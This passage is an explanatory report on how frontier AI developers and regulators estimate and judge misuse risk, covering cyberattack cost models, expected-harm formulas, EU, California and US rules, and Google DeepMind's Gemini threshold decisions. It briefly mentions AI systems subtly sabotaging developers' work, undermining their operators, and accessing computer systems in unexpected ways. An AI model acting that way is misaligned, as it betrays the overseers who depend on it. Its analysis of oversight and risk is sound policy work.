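In the invented attack, the model halves the cost of weaponization and exploitation, so the total cost falls from 100 to 70. A developer that tested only exploitation would find a saving of 10, a third of the actual 30. Even a model that eliminated the cost of exploitation would save only 20.

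Lower costs can lead to more attacks. A group with a budget of 700 could afford seven attacks at the old price and ten at the new one. A group that could raise only 80 couldn't afford an attack at the old price but could at the new one.

Cost estimates also help developers interpret test results. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier Google model, on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded about 40% of the time at staying hidden but only about 6% at exploiting flaws. Existing tests focused much more on exploitation, so a developer relying on them could have missed what the model did best.

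But staying hidden matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together made up only about 10% of the cost of the average attack. A model that is good at it may therefore save an attacker little money. It could still be valuable in a way that cost alone doesn't capture, because an attacker who gets caught loses everything already spent.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Including a single case, the 2020 espionage campaign known as SolarWinds, raised the researchers' average cost for the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The choice of a skilled Google employee as the reference attacker also matters, because a model might save that person two days of programming but enable a beginner to write software they couldn't have written at all without it.

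Google DeepMind uses its cost estimates to interpret its tests and to judge how well its safeguards work. Since version 3 of the Framework, it has tried to assess more directly how much expected harm a model adds, instead of looking mainly at capability. To estimate harm from cost, however, a developer also needs to know how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

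### What did AI developers borrow from older industries?

Engineers in other industries have long estimated the chance of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. The study made the first large-scale use of two techniques for calculating the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

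Probabilistic risk assessment uses fault trees and event trees. In a fault tree, engineers start from the disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from the first failure and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. For example, if a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the backup system fails in 1 of every 100 such cases, both happen about once in 100,000 years.

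The same logic applies to cyberattacks, which also have several steps. If an attacker must complete three steps and has a 50% chance of completing each one once the previous step is done, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attack succeeds about 34% of the time. Modest improvements across several steps can matter more than a large improvement in one.

The nuclear industry also offers a precedent for using expert judgment where data are scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of structured expert estimates for power plants.

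But engineers know a reactor's parts and can list most of the ways it might fail. A general-purpose AI model operates in far more varied settings, and nobody can fully inspect how it reaches its decisions. Human attackers also adapt. Risk modeling for frontier AI is still at an early stage compared with risk modeling in other safety-critical industries, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are.

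### Can a test score be turned into an estimate of harm?

Murray and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks. They argue that developers who only check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can't tell how much their safeguards reduce the risk, because they haven't measured the risk. Their model combines four factors for each of the nine scenarios:

**expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

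Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts each makes by 20%, the chance of success from 5% to 7%, and the damage per success by 10%, the expected harm rises to about $22 million a year, more than double, even though none of the four changes is dramatic.

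The researchers first used past incidents and expert review to set a baseline in which AI gave attackers no significant help. They then used scores on two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what AI could do. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair.

No data directly link these scores to real attacks, so the team asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the link. For example, an expert would estimate how many attackers there would be if AI could solve a particular challenge, and give the lowest and highest plausible figures. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine made their estimates separately, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and then estimated again.

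Just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible figures. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible harm for each scenario.

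In the model, AI with October 2025 capabilities increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm rose further when the researchers assumed that AI could solve every task in both test sets. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The AI estimator attributed this to the possibility that current tools could mislead or hinder attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall may come from the method.

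These results are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both humans and the AI estimated, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the humans predicted a much larger increase, possibly more than ten times the AI's. Their estimates of the chance of success were fairly close, but the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities. The model multiplies four factors, so if each estimate is double the true value, the result is 16 times too high.

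The tests also don't measure phishing well, though it shows the largest increase in the results. Phishing depends on social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), which neither test set measures. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in comparing scenarios and in showing where experts disagree. A developer could use the results to decide which defenses to strengthen first, but not to claim that a release would cause less than a certain amount of damage.

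The model also leaves out much of what a holistic assessment should cover. It assumes attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond with new measures. In Google DeepMind's terms, it estimates inherent risk rather than residual risk. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If that chance were 10% in the invented example, the extra $12 million of harm would fall to about $1.2 million.

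*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but adds a multiplier for how a developer releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same test score can therefore lead to different estimates of harm.

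The numbers in the model are illustrative assumptions, and the evidence is weakest for the release multipliers. Even the starting estimate, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

### When developers don't put a number on the harm

Past attacks give researchers some data on cyber risks, but they have much less data on biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Google DeepMind makes rough estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention, but it calls these estimates highly uncertain.

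Google DeepMind doesn't try to quantify the eventual harm from automating AI research. It considered the scenarios too abstract, uncertain and novel to model in numbers, since there are no historical cases to learn from. Its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro instead identified four main concerns: more people could become able to build dangerous AI; developers could come to depend on AI systems that subtly sabotage their work; international relations could become less stable or economic power more concentrated; and progress could become too fast for institutions to keep up.

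Google DeepMind set its two critical capability levels for AI research and development at points that indicated "in a holistic sense" that stronger safeguards were needed. One covers AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost as the human researchers.

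Anterola and colleagues also base their threshold for AI research on the pace of progress. They would measure AI progress, establish its usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This is easier than predicting the harm from much faster AI research, but a break in the trend wouldn't show how bad the consequences might be. A developer also couldn't use it to calculate how much a safeguard reduces the harm, which it could at least attempt for a cyberattack.

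## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and by what standard?

In most cases the developer decides, using a standard it wrote itself. Better tests can help it establish how large the remaining risk is, but whether that is too much is a value judgment. Two people who agree on every figure can therefore still disagree about releasing the model.

### Why a test score can't settle the question

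In an example with invented numbers, terrorists around the world attempt 10 biological attacks a year. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people, so the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A new model would raise the chance of success to 1.5%.

**extra expected deaths = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success**

**500 = 10 × 0.5% × 10,000**

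The developer then adds safeguards that stop 95% of attackers from getting useful help. The other 5% still get it, so the model adds 25 expected deaths a year.

A capability test helps the developer estimate only one of these inputs, the rise in the chance of success. The developer needs other evidence to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how many deaths would result. Even if it knew every input exactly, it would still have to decide whether 25 deaths a year were too many. One reviewer might reject any increase in the risk of mass murder, while another might accept the 25 deaths because the model speeds up vaccine research.

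The average also doesn't show how the deaths would happen. With the safeguards in place, the model adds one successful attack every 400 years on average, killing 10,000 people. Some people would consider this worse than a product that kills 25 people every year, and others would treat the two alike. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed fields such as aviation and nuclear power and found that regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill several.

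A single bad estimate can change whether a model passes. Suppose the developer accepts up to 100 extra expected deaths a year. A model that adds 25 expected deaths would pass. But if there are 100 attempts a year rather than 10, the model adds 250 and fails. It also fails if each attack kills 100,000 people, or if the safeguards stop only half of the attackers.

The gap between the human and AI estimates in Murray and colleagues' study of cyberattacks makes errors of this size plausible. Developers can also overestimate a risk. If there is only one attempt a year, the model adds 2.5 expected deaths, and a developer with a limit of 10 would be holding it back unnecessarily.

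### Five possible standards

The same model can pass one standard and fail another. The table applies five standards to the invented model, adding one invented fact for each.

| The risk is acceptable if... | Further invented fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold:** the model is below the threshold | The threshold is a rise of 1 percentage point in attackers' chance of success | Acceptable, even without safeguards |
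| **Marginal risk:** the release adds little to the risk from models that are already public | An equally capable public model has weaker safeguards | Acceptable |
| **Numerical limit:** the estimated risk is below a fixed figure | The limit is 100 extra expected deaths a year | Acceptable, unless an estimate is badly wrong |
| **As low as reasonably practicable:** reducing the risk further would cost far too much for what it achieved | Identity checks for $2 million a year would cut the 25 deaths to 5 | Not acceptable until the developer adds the checks |
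| **Benefits against harms:** the benefits outweigh the harms | The model's medical research would save 20 lives a year | Not acceptable |

The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate harm. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies rely mainly on them for now.

The main objection is that the threshold may be in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies seemed to set thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, for example if few attackers can get access to the model or if society has strong defenses. A company may also tolerate far more risk in one area than in another without realizing it, because hacking skill and persuasiveness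 have no common unit.

Marginal risk is appealing because withholding a model does little good if attackers can already use an equally capable one. But the result depends on the baseline, and Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether this should be a world without current AI, a world with only competitors' models, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models.

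Small additions can also accumulate. If ten companies release models one after another, and each adds 25 expected deaths a year to the risk from earlier models, the total increase is 250 a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

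A numerical limit, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, applies directly to the harm people care about. US aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours. A limit on expected deaths would let an AI developer compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it would save the most lives. The developer would also be free to choose the cheapest safeguards that work, and would have a reason to invent better ones.

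The risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few disasters that could provide data, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which have intelligence about terrorists. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure.

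Koessler and colleagues concluded that numerical limits on risk should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. Companies could use these limits to help set capability thresholds by choosing a limit, working out how a model could lead to harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Copying a limit from another industry still requires a value judgment, because existing limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British safety body considers a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. A Swiss agency sets the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter.

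The invented model would fail even the British limit. With safeguards, it adds about a 1 in 400 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is 25 times the probability the limit allows for a disaster that kills 1,000. The comparison is rough, because the British limit covers one activity in one country and people could use the model anywhere. But a risk that is acceptable when measured as 25 expected deaths a year can still fail a limit on the probability of a disaster.

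Many industries combine numerical limits with a duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", an idea that originated in a 1974 British workplace safety law. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. In Britain's nuclear industry, this limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per plant each year that a member of the public dies. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

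The advantage is that a company can't stop reducing risk as soon as it gets below the upper limit. In the table, the identity checks cost $100,000 for each expected death they prevent, so a developer would struggle to call them disproportionate. If a further measure prevented one more expected death for $5 billion, the developer would have a much better case for refusing. Critics object that the rule is vague, makes companies too cautious and holds back innovation. With AI, outsiders may also be unable to check a developer's claim that a safeguard would be too expensive.

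A standard that counts only harm could reject a model that saves far more lives than it takes, which is a strong argument for weighing benefits against harms. But benefits are hard to measure. Shipping regulators worked out from aviation how much benefit an activity should bring for each expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Using revenue to measure the benefits of AI would undercount scientific advances that earn the developer little money.

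The people who benefit may also be different from the people who are harmed. The victims of a biological attack might never have used the model or agreed to bear any risk from it. Comparing total benefits with total harms ignores this, although some standards in other fields require the consent of the people affected. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define how much risk society should accept, because otherwise companies decide this implicitly each time they release a model.

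### Which standards does Google DeepMind use?

Google DeepMind combines several of these standards but sets no numerical limit. A model that reaches none of the company's capability thresholds passes automatically, because Google DeepMind expects such a model to lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

The company therefore makes the value judgment in advance, when it sets each threshold. Its misuse thresholds refer to additional expected harm at a "severe" scale, but the Framework doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe.

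If models below a threshold pass automatically, a model just below it can end up more dangerous than one just above it. Suppose again that the threshold is a rise of 1 percentage point in the attackers' chance of success. A model that raises it by 0.9 points adds 900 expected deaths a year and passes without safeguards. A model that raises it by 1.1 points would add 1,100, but it needs a review to pass, and safeguards that stop 95% of attackers would reduce the deaths to 55. The model that passed automatically would then add about 16 times as many expected deaths as the one that needed a review.

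Some models of this kind may reach Google DeepMind's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). The company has no TCL for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It may still have other reasons to add safeguards to a model that is below every threshold, but this part of the Framework doesn't require them.

The company can still judge the remaining risk acceptable when a model reaches a misuse threshold, partly because of the model's safeguards, a limited release or a competitor's weaker safeguards. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, but it can compare the model with other public models to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the invented model were above the threshold, it could add 500 expected deaths by the first comparison and almost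 none by the second. Both figures could be correct, but the second gets smaller as the rest of the industry becomes less careful.

For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, the Framework lists the model's own propensities, rather than competitors' models, among the factors for judging whether a deployed model's safeguards are adequate. This makes sense, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make Google's own model less likely to undermine its operators. The review for these risks also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as using a model to automate AI research.

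Separate rules govern how the company protects a model's weights from theft. The company can apply the security level it recommends for the threshold, or judge that another level is adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. That decision is hard to reverse, because the company can't recall copies people have downloaded.

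Google DeepMind also says that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Like the British rule, this lets the burden of a safeguard count against it. But the British rule favors safety until that burden is grossly disproportionate, whereas the Framework doesn't specify how much weight safety should get.

The Framework assigns the decision to the "appropriate governance function". The company describes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating difficult cases, but doesn't name the people or committee with the final say. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) also needs a safety case.

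If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments. The Framework doesn't give governments or any other outsider a veto. This lets the company respond quickly to new evidence, but without a figure for acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether it has applied the same standard to two models.

### What the European Union requires

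The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it identifies partly by the computing power used in training. The Act requires measures that are proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but it sets no maximum number of expected deaths.

A code of practice gives more detail. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis from a Dutch organization, calls the code voluntary but the default way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the code's safety and security chapter as independent experts (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described it in 2025 as the clearest account so far of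 how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

A developer that signs this part of the code agrees to identify systemic risks, analyze them, and determine whether they are acceptable. It must set its own criteria for acceptance and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, shows one way this could work. The developer divides each risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its models haven't reached. One example tier covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer lists the safeguards each tier requires and goes ahead only if it judges each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable.

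The template also calls for a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the assessment is. In the invented example, the developer accepts 100 extra expected deaths a year and estimates 25. If it thinks the estimate could be ten times too low, it could require an estimate of 10 or less, and the model would fail. The margin protects against mistakes in measuring the risk, but it doesn't show whether 100 was a reasonable limit.

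Not every change to a model calls for a full assessment. Under the template, lighter and possibly automated tests are enough at certain points during development:

- each time effective compute doubles;
- after each round of post-training;
- before more teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools.

The developer does a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another if the model's abilities, its propensities or the reasons for accepting the risk change materially.

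The developer also reassesses its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip a model that hasn't changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office, that will be followed by a more capable model within a month, or that counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. A similarly safe model is also exempt from outside evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also exempts developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

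These exemptions save work on models that differ little from ones already assessed, but they also let a developer use one faulty assessment to justify several later releases. Following the procedure doesn't guarantee a safe result, and METR states that it doesn't believe its own template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The main difference between the EU and the other systems is that a regulator can overrule the developer. The developer makes the first decision and doesn't need the European Commission's permission to release a model. But from August 2026, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model, and the Commission can also restrict the model's sale.

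### What California and the US accord require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on disclosure. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

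The best argument for this approach is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to choose a good standard. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. A law that produces evidence can help them write better rules later.

But verifying a company's risk claims doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a company discloses that its model adds 25 expected deaths a year and that it accepts this risk. The state could check the evidence for that estimate and whether the safeguards work as described. SB 53 gives the state no figure to compare with the estimate, and no power to refuse the release because the estimate is too high. Ziosi sees the law as a first step and argues that California needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

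At the national level, the main commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord they called "morally binding". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the controls work, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the results.

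Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for their technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported.

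The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or how independent an auditor must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might, for example, review controls it had helped design, or agree to leave out a major risk. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

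Under the accord, better auditors would still assess only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, and nobody outside the company can overrule that decision. An auditor could confirm that every control works at a company willing to accept 500 extra expected deaths a year.

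## What happened when Google's alert thresholds were reached?

Since 2025, Gemini models have reached Google DeepMind's alert thresholds in two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each time, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, the company concluded that the model was below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), though for one model it did so only after the release.

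The table covers the models with alerts in that period. The dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's short summaries of each model's design and test results.

| Model | Date of model card | Cyber alert reached? | CBRN alert reached? | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | June 27, 2025 (last update) | Yes | No | No |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think** | August 1, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Cyber: no. CBRN: undecided at release, later no |
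| **Gemini 3 Pro** | November 18, 2025 | Yes | No, under revised rules | No |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | February 19, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | August 13, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

### The first cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, but its early users couldn't have known this, because Google released the model before publishing a model card. On April 9, 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published the card, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

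Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was available by May 9, when the company updated it. The detailed technical report was to follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. An alert is meant to prompt safeguards, and it can do that even if nobody outside the company hears about it. But outsiders can't judge whether the company responded adequately if they don't know that an alert threshold was reached.

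Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that by August the company had added safeguards against cyber misuse and was testing more often. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses at once before it answers. It also met the cyber alert threshold, although it solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the company's "key skills" test. On a separate test of autonomous attacks, it solved 86 of the 89 easy and medium challenges but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. Both results fit the idea of a safety buffer, because the model triggered the alert while it still failed most of the hard challenges.

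### A release with the CBRN question open

Deep Think performed so differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google ran its full set of evaluations again. This time, Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for CBRN threats. It had enough technical knowledge to help with some stages of some attack scenarios, and it scored higher than earlier models on all three sets of multiple-choice questions that Google reported.

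Google DeepMind couldn't yet tell whether Deep Think had also reached the CCL. Its rules at the time allowed it to delay a release, but it released the model, relying on extra safeguards and an internal safety case. The safeguards included blocking dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse and closing abusive accounts. Testers also tried to get around the safeguards. Security for the model's weights already met the level the company recommended for a model at this CCL.

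The decision belonged to the company's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that Google DeepMind says makes release decisions. Because the model might be capable enough to help an attacker, the council had to rely on the safeguards being good enough in that case.

The model reached the alert threshold and may also have reached the CCL in the same round of tests, so it needed the kind of wider assessment that an early warning is supposed to make unnecessary. Either the buffer between the two levels was too narrow for a jump of this size, or the tests were too imprecise to separate them.

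Google had some reasons to think the danger was limited even without safeguards. A real attack requires restricted materials and specialized skills, and often fails. Google also kept the details of its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers, which was sensible but left outsiders unable to check the argument for release.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL, but its summary gave no details of the analysis. If the conclusion is right, the August release was safer than the company could show at the time, and holding the model back would have delayed it because of a false alarm.

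### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder cyber test

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google counted them because experts who read the transcripts judged that it could probably have solved both the intended way.

The score put the model over the alert threshold, and the test could measure almost no further progress. The company had expected this and had worked with an outside partner on 13 harder challenges. The older challenges each test one difficult part of an attack, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. The newer ones require the model to carry out a whole attack, which might involve studying a network, breaking into one machine, mapping what is connected to it and then breaking into another.

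Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. After security experts reviewed the evidence, Google DeepMind treated this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

The scoring rule favored the model. Testers gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, but only about a 10% chance in 10 attempts. Failing all 13 challenges under this rule is fairly good evidence that the model couldn't reliably carry out such attacks alone.

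A score of zero is weaker evidence about how far away the model was, because a model that completes four steps out of five gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. The cyber CCL also concerns help for human attackers, who could take over at the step where the model gets stuck. Google used its cost estimates for each phase of an attack to judge how much such partial help would be worth.

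Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Google DeepMind didn't name the testers, and Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that he couldn't tell whether they were reputable. He argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts when a model comes out.

### Why did the CBRN alert disappear?

Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025, but the more advanced Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November. On September 22, between the two assessments, Google published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which redefined the CCL.

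Under the old definition, a model reached the CCL if it could significantly help a low-resourced actor with scientific procedures and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new definition covers actors with low to medium resources and requires that the model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Including actors with more resources may have made the threshold stricter, because they are better able to use technical advice. But the change from ability to expected harm could make it looser, because expected harm also depends on how many people would try and how often they would fail.

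Google DeepMind said the revised framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". In the company's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's answers were accurate but contained little that wasn't already on the web, and lacked the detail that an attacker with few resources would need. Its help mostly saved time. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that it could save time for people with technical training, but helped little or even hindered people with less training.

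The worry is that a company can move a threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Suppose a swimming pool is meant to close when its chlorine level reaches 5, but when that happens, the manager announces that the correct limit is 7. The manager may have learned something about chlorine or may just want to keep the pool open, so swimmers need to know what, if anything, the manager learned.

It would help to score both models under both sets of rules. The company's November summary gives two of the four results:

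| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep Think** | Alert reached | Not given |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Not given | Alert not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro missed the new alert threshold either because the new rules made it harder to reach or because the model was less capable than Deep Think in some way that mattered. The threshold probably did move, because the published scores show Gemini 3 Pro doing notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA, with no significant change on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. These were multiple-choice tests, though, so the scores can't prove it.

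Raising a threshold can still be justified if the company learned that it had overestimated the danger when it set the old one. For example, it might have assumed that 10% of novices with good instructions would succeed in making a pathogen, when only 1% did in a later laboratory trial. The expected harm would then be a tenth of the earlier estimate, and a higher threshold would be reasonable. If none of the estimates had changed, the case for raising the threshold would be much weaker.

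Google DeepMind considered some evidence of this kind, preliminary results from a randomized trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work. But it didn't say which estimates the trial had changed, or by how much. In announcing version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) referred only in general terms to lessons from using earlier versions.

Google's new rules came 52 days after the Deep Think card and 57 days before the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google could have been responding to what it had learned from Deep Think or preparing for the next release, and the timing doesn't show which. A dated record of its reasons, written before anyone had tested Gemini 3 Pro, would help distinguish these explanations, as would a review by an outsider with access to the confidential threat models.

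Two later events are evidence against the idea that Google simply moves its thresholds out of reach. In April 2026, it added a lower CBRN threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). In August 2026, a Gemini model again reached the CBRN alert threshold under the revised framework.

The recalibration also had less practical effect than the new verdict might suggest. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro even though the model was below the alert threshold. The main drawback was that the alert became less useful as a public signal, because a reader who compared the two verdicts without knowing about the new rules might have thought the risk had fallen.

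### The second CBRN alert

The company's descriptions of its models' CBRN knowledge became more worrying over the next nine months. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's information was accurate and "occasionally actionable". By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could give highly accurate and actionable information but left gaps at critical stages, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The newer model was still below the alert threshold.

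In August, some of the experts testing Gemini 3.7 Flash got accurate, actionable information for every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that this put the model over the alert threshold. The company still ruled out the CCL "with reasonable confidence" because the average score across the experts was modest and they had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

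The need for steering is a real obstacle for an amateur, who might not know which details were missing, let alone how to ask for them. A modest average score is less reassuring, because if one tester in five can get the full instructions, the model could still be very useful to an attacker who is as skilled as that tester, or who gets the instructions from someone who is.

The results for the two CBRN thresholds are also hard to reconcile. Google DeepMind ruled out the lower threshold, the TCL, because the model lacked the depth to complete the most important attack scenarios. Yet it judged that the model had reached the alert for the higher one because some experts had obtained information for every stage of an attack. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference in the card. The two assessments may have used different scenarios, in which case the thresholds aren't points on a single scale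 and a model could reach the "higher" one first.

The timing of the alert did fit Google's idea of a safety buffer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February. Six months later, Gemini 3.7 Flash was above it but, by Google's assessment, still below the CCL, so the buffer was wide enough for that period.

The cyber alert remained in force throughout. Because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold, Google ran additional tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without its Deep Think mode. It found that the newer model was better at hacking but still below the CCL. When the testers accounted for the cost of the extra computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. This matters for a threshold based on what attackers can afford, because they have little reason to pay more for a mode that achieves no more.

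The alert also affected how the company treated smaller updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) report that neither model had meaningful new abilities in the areas the Framework covers, so the company relied mainly on its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it ran additional cyber tests on both because earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and found both below the CCL.

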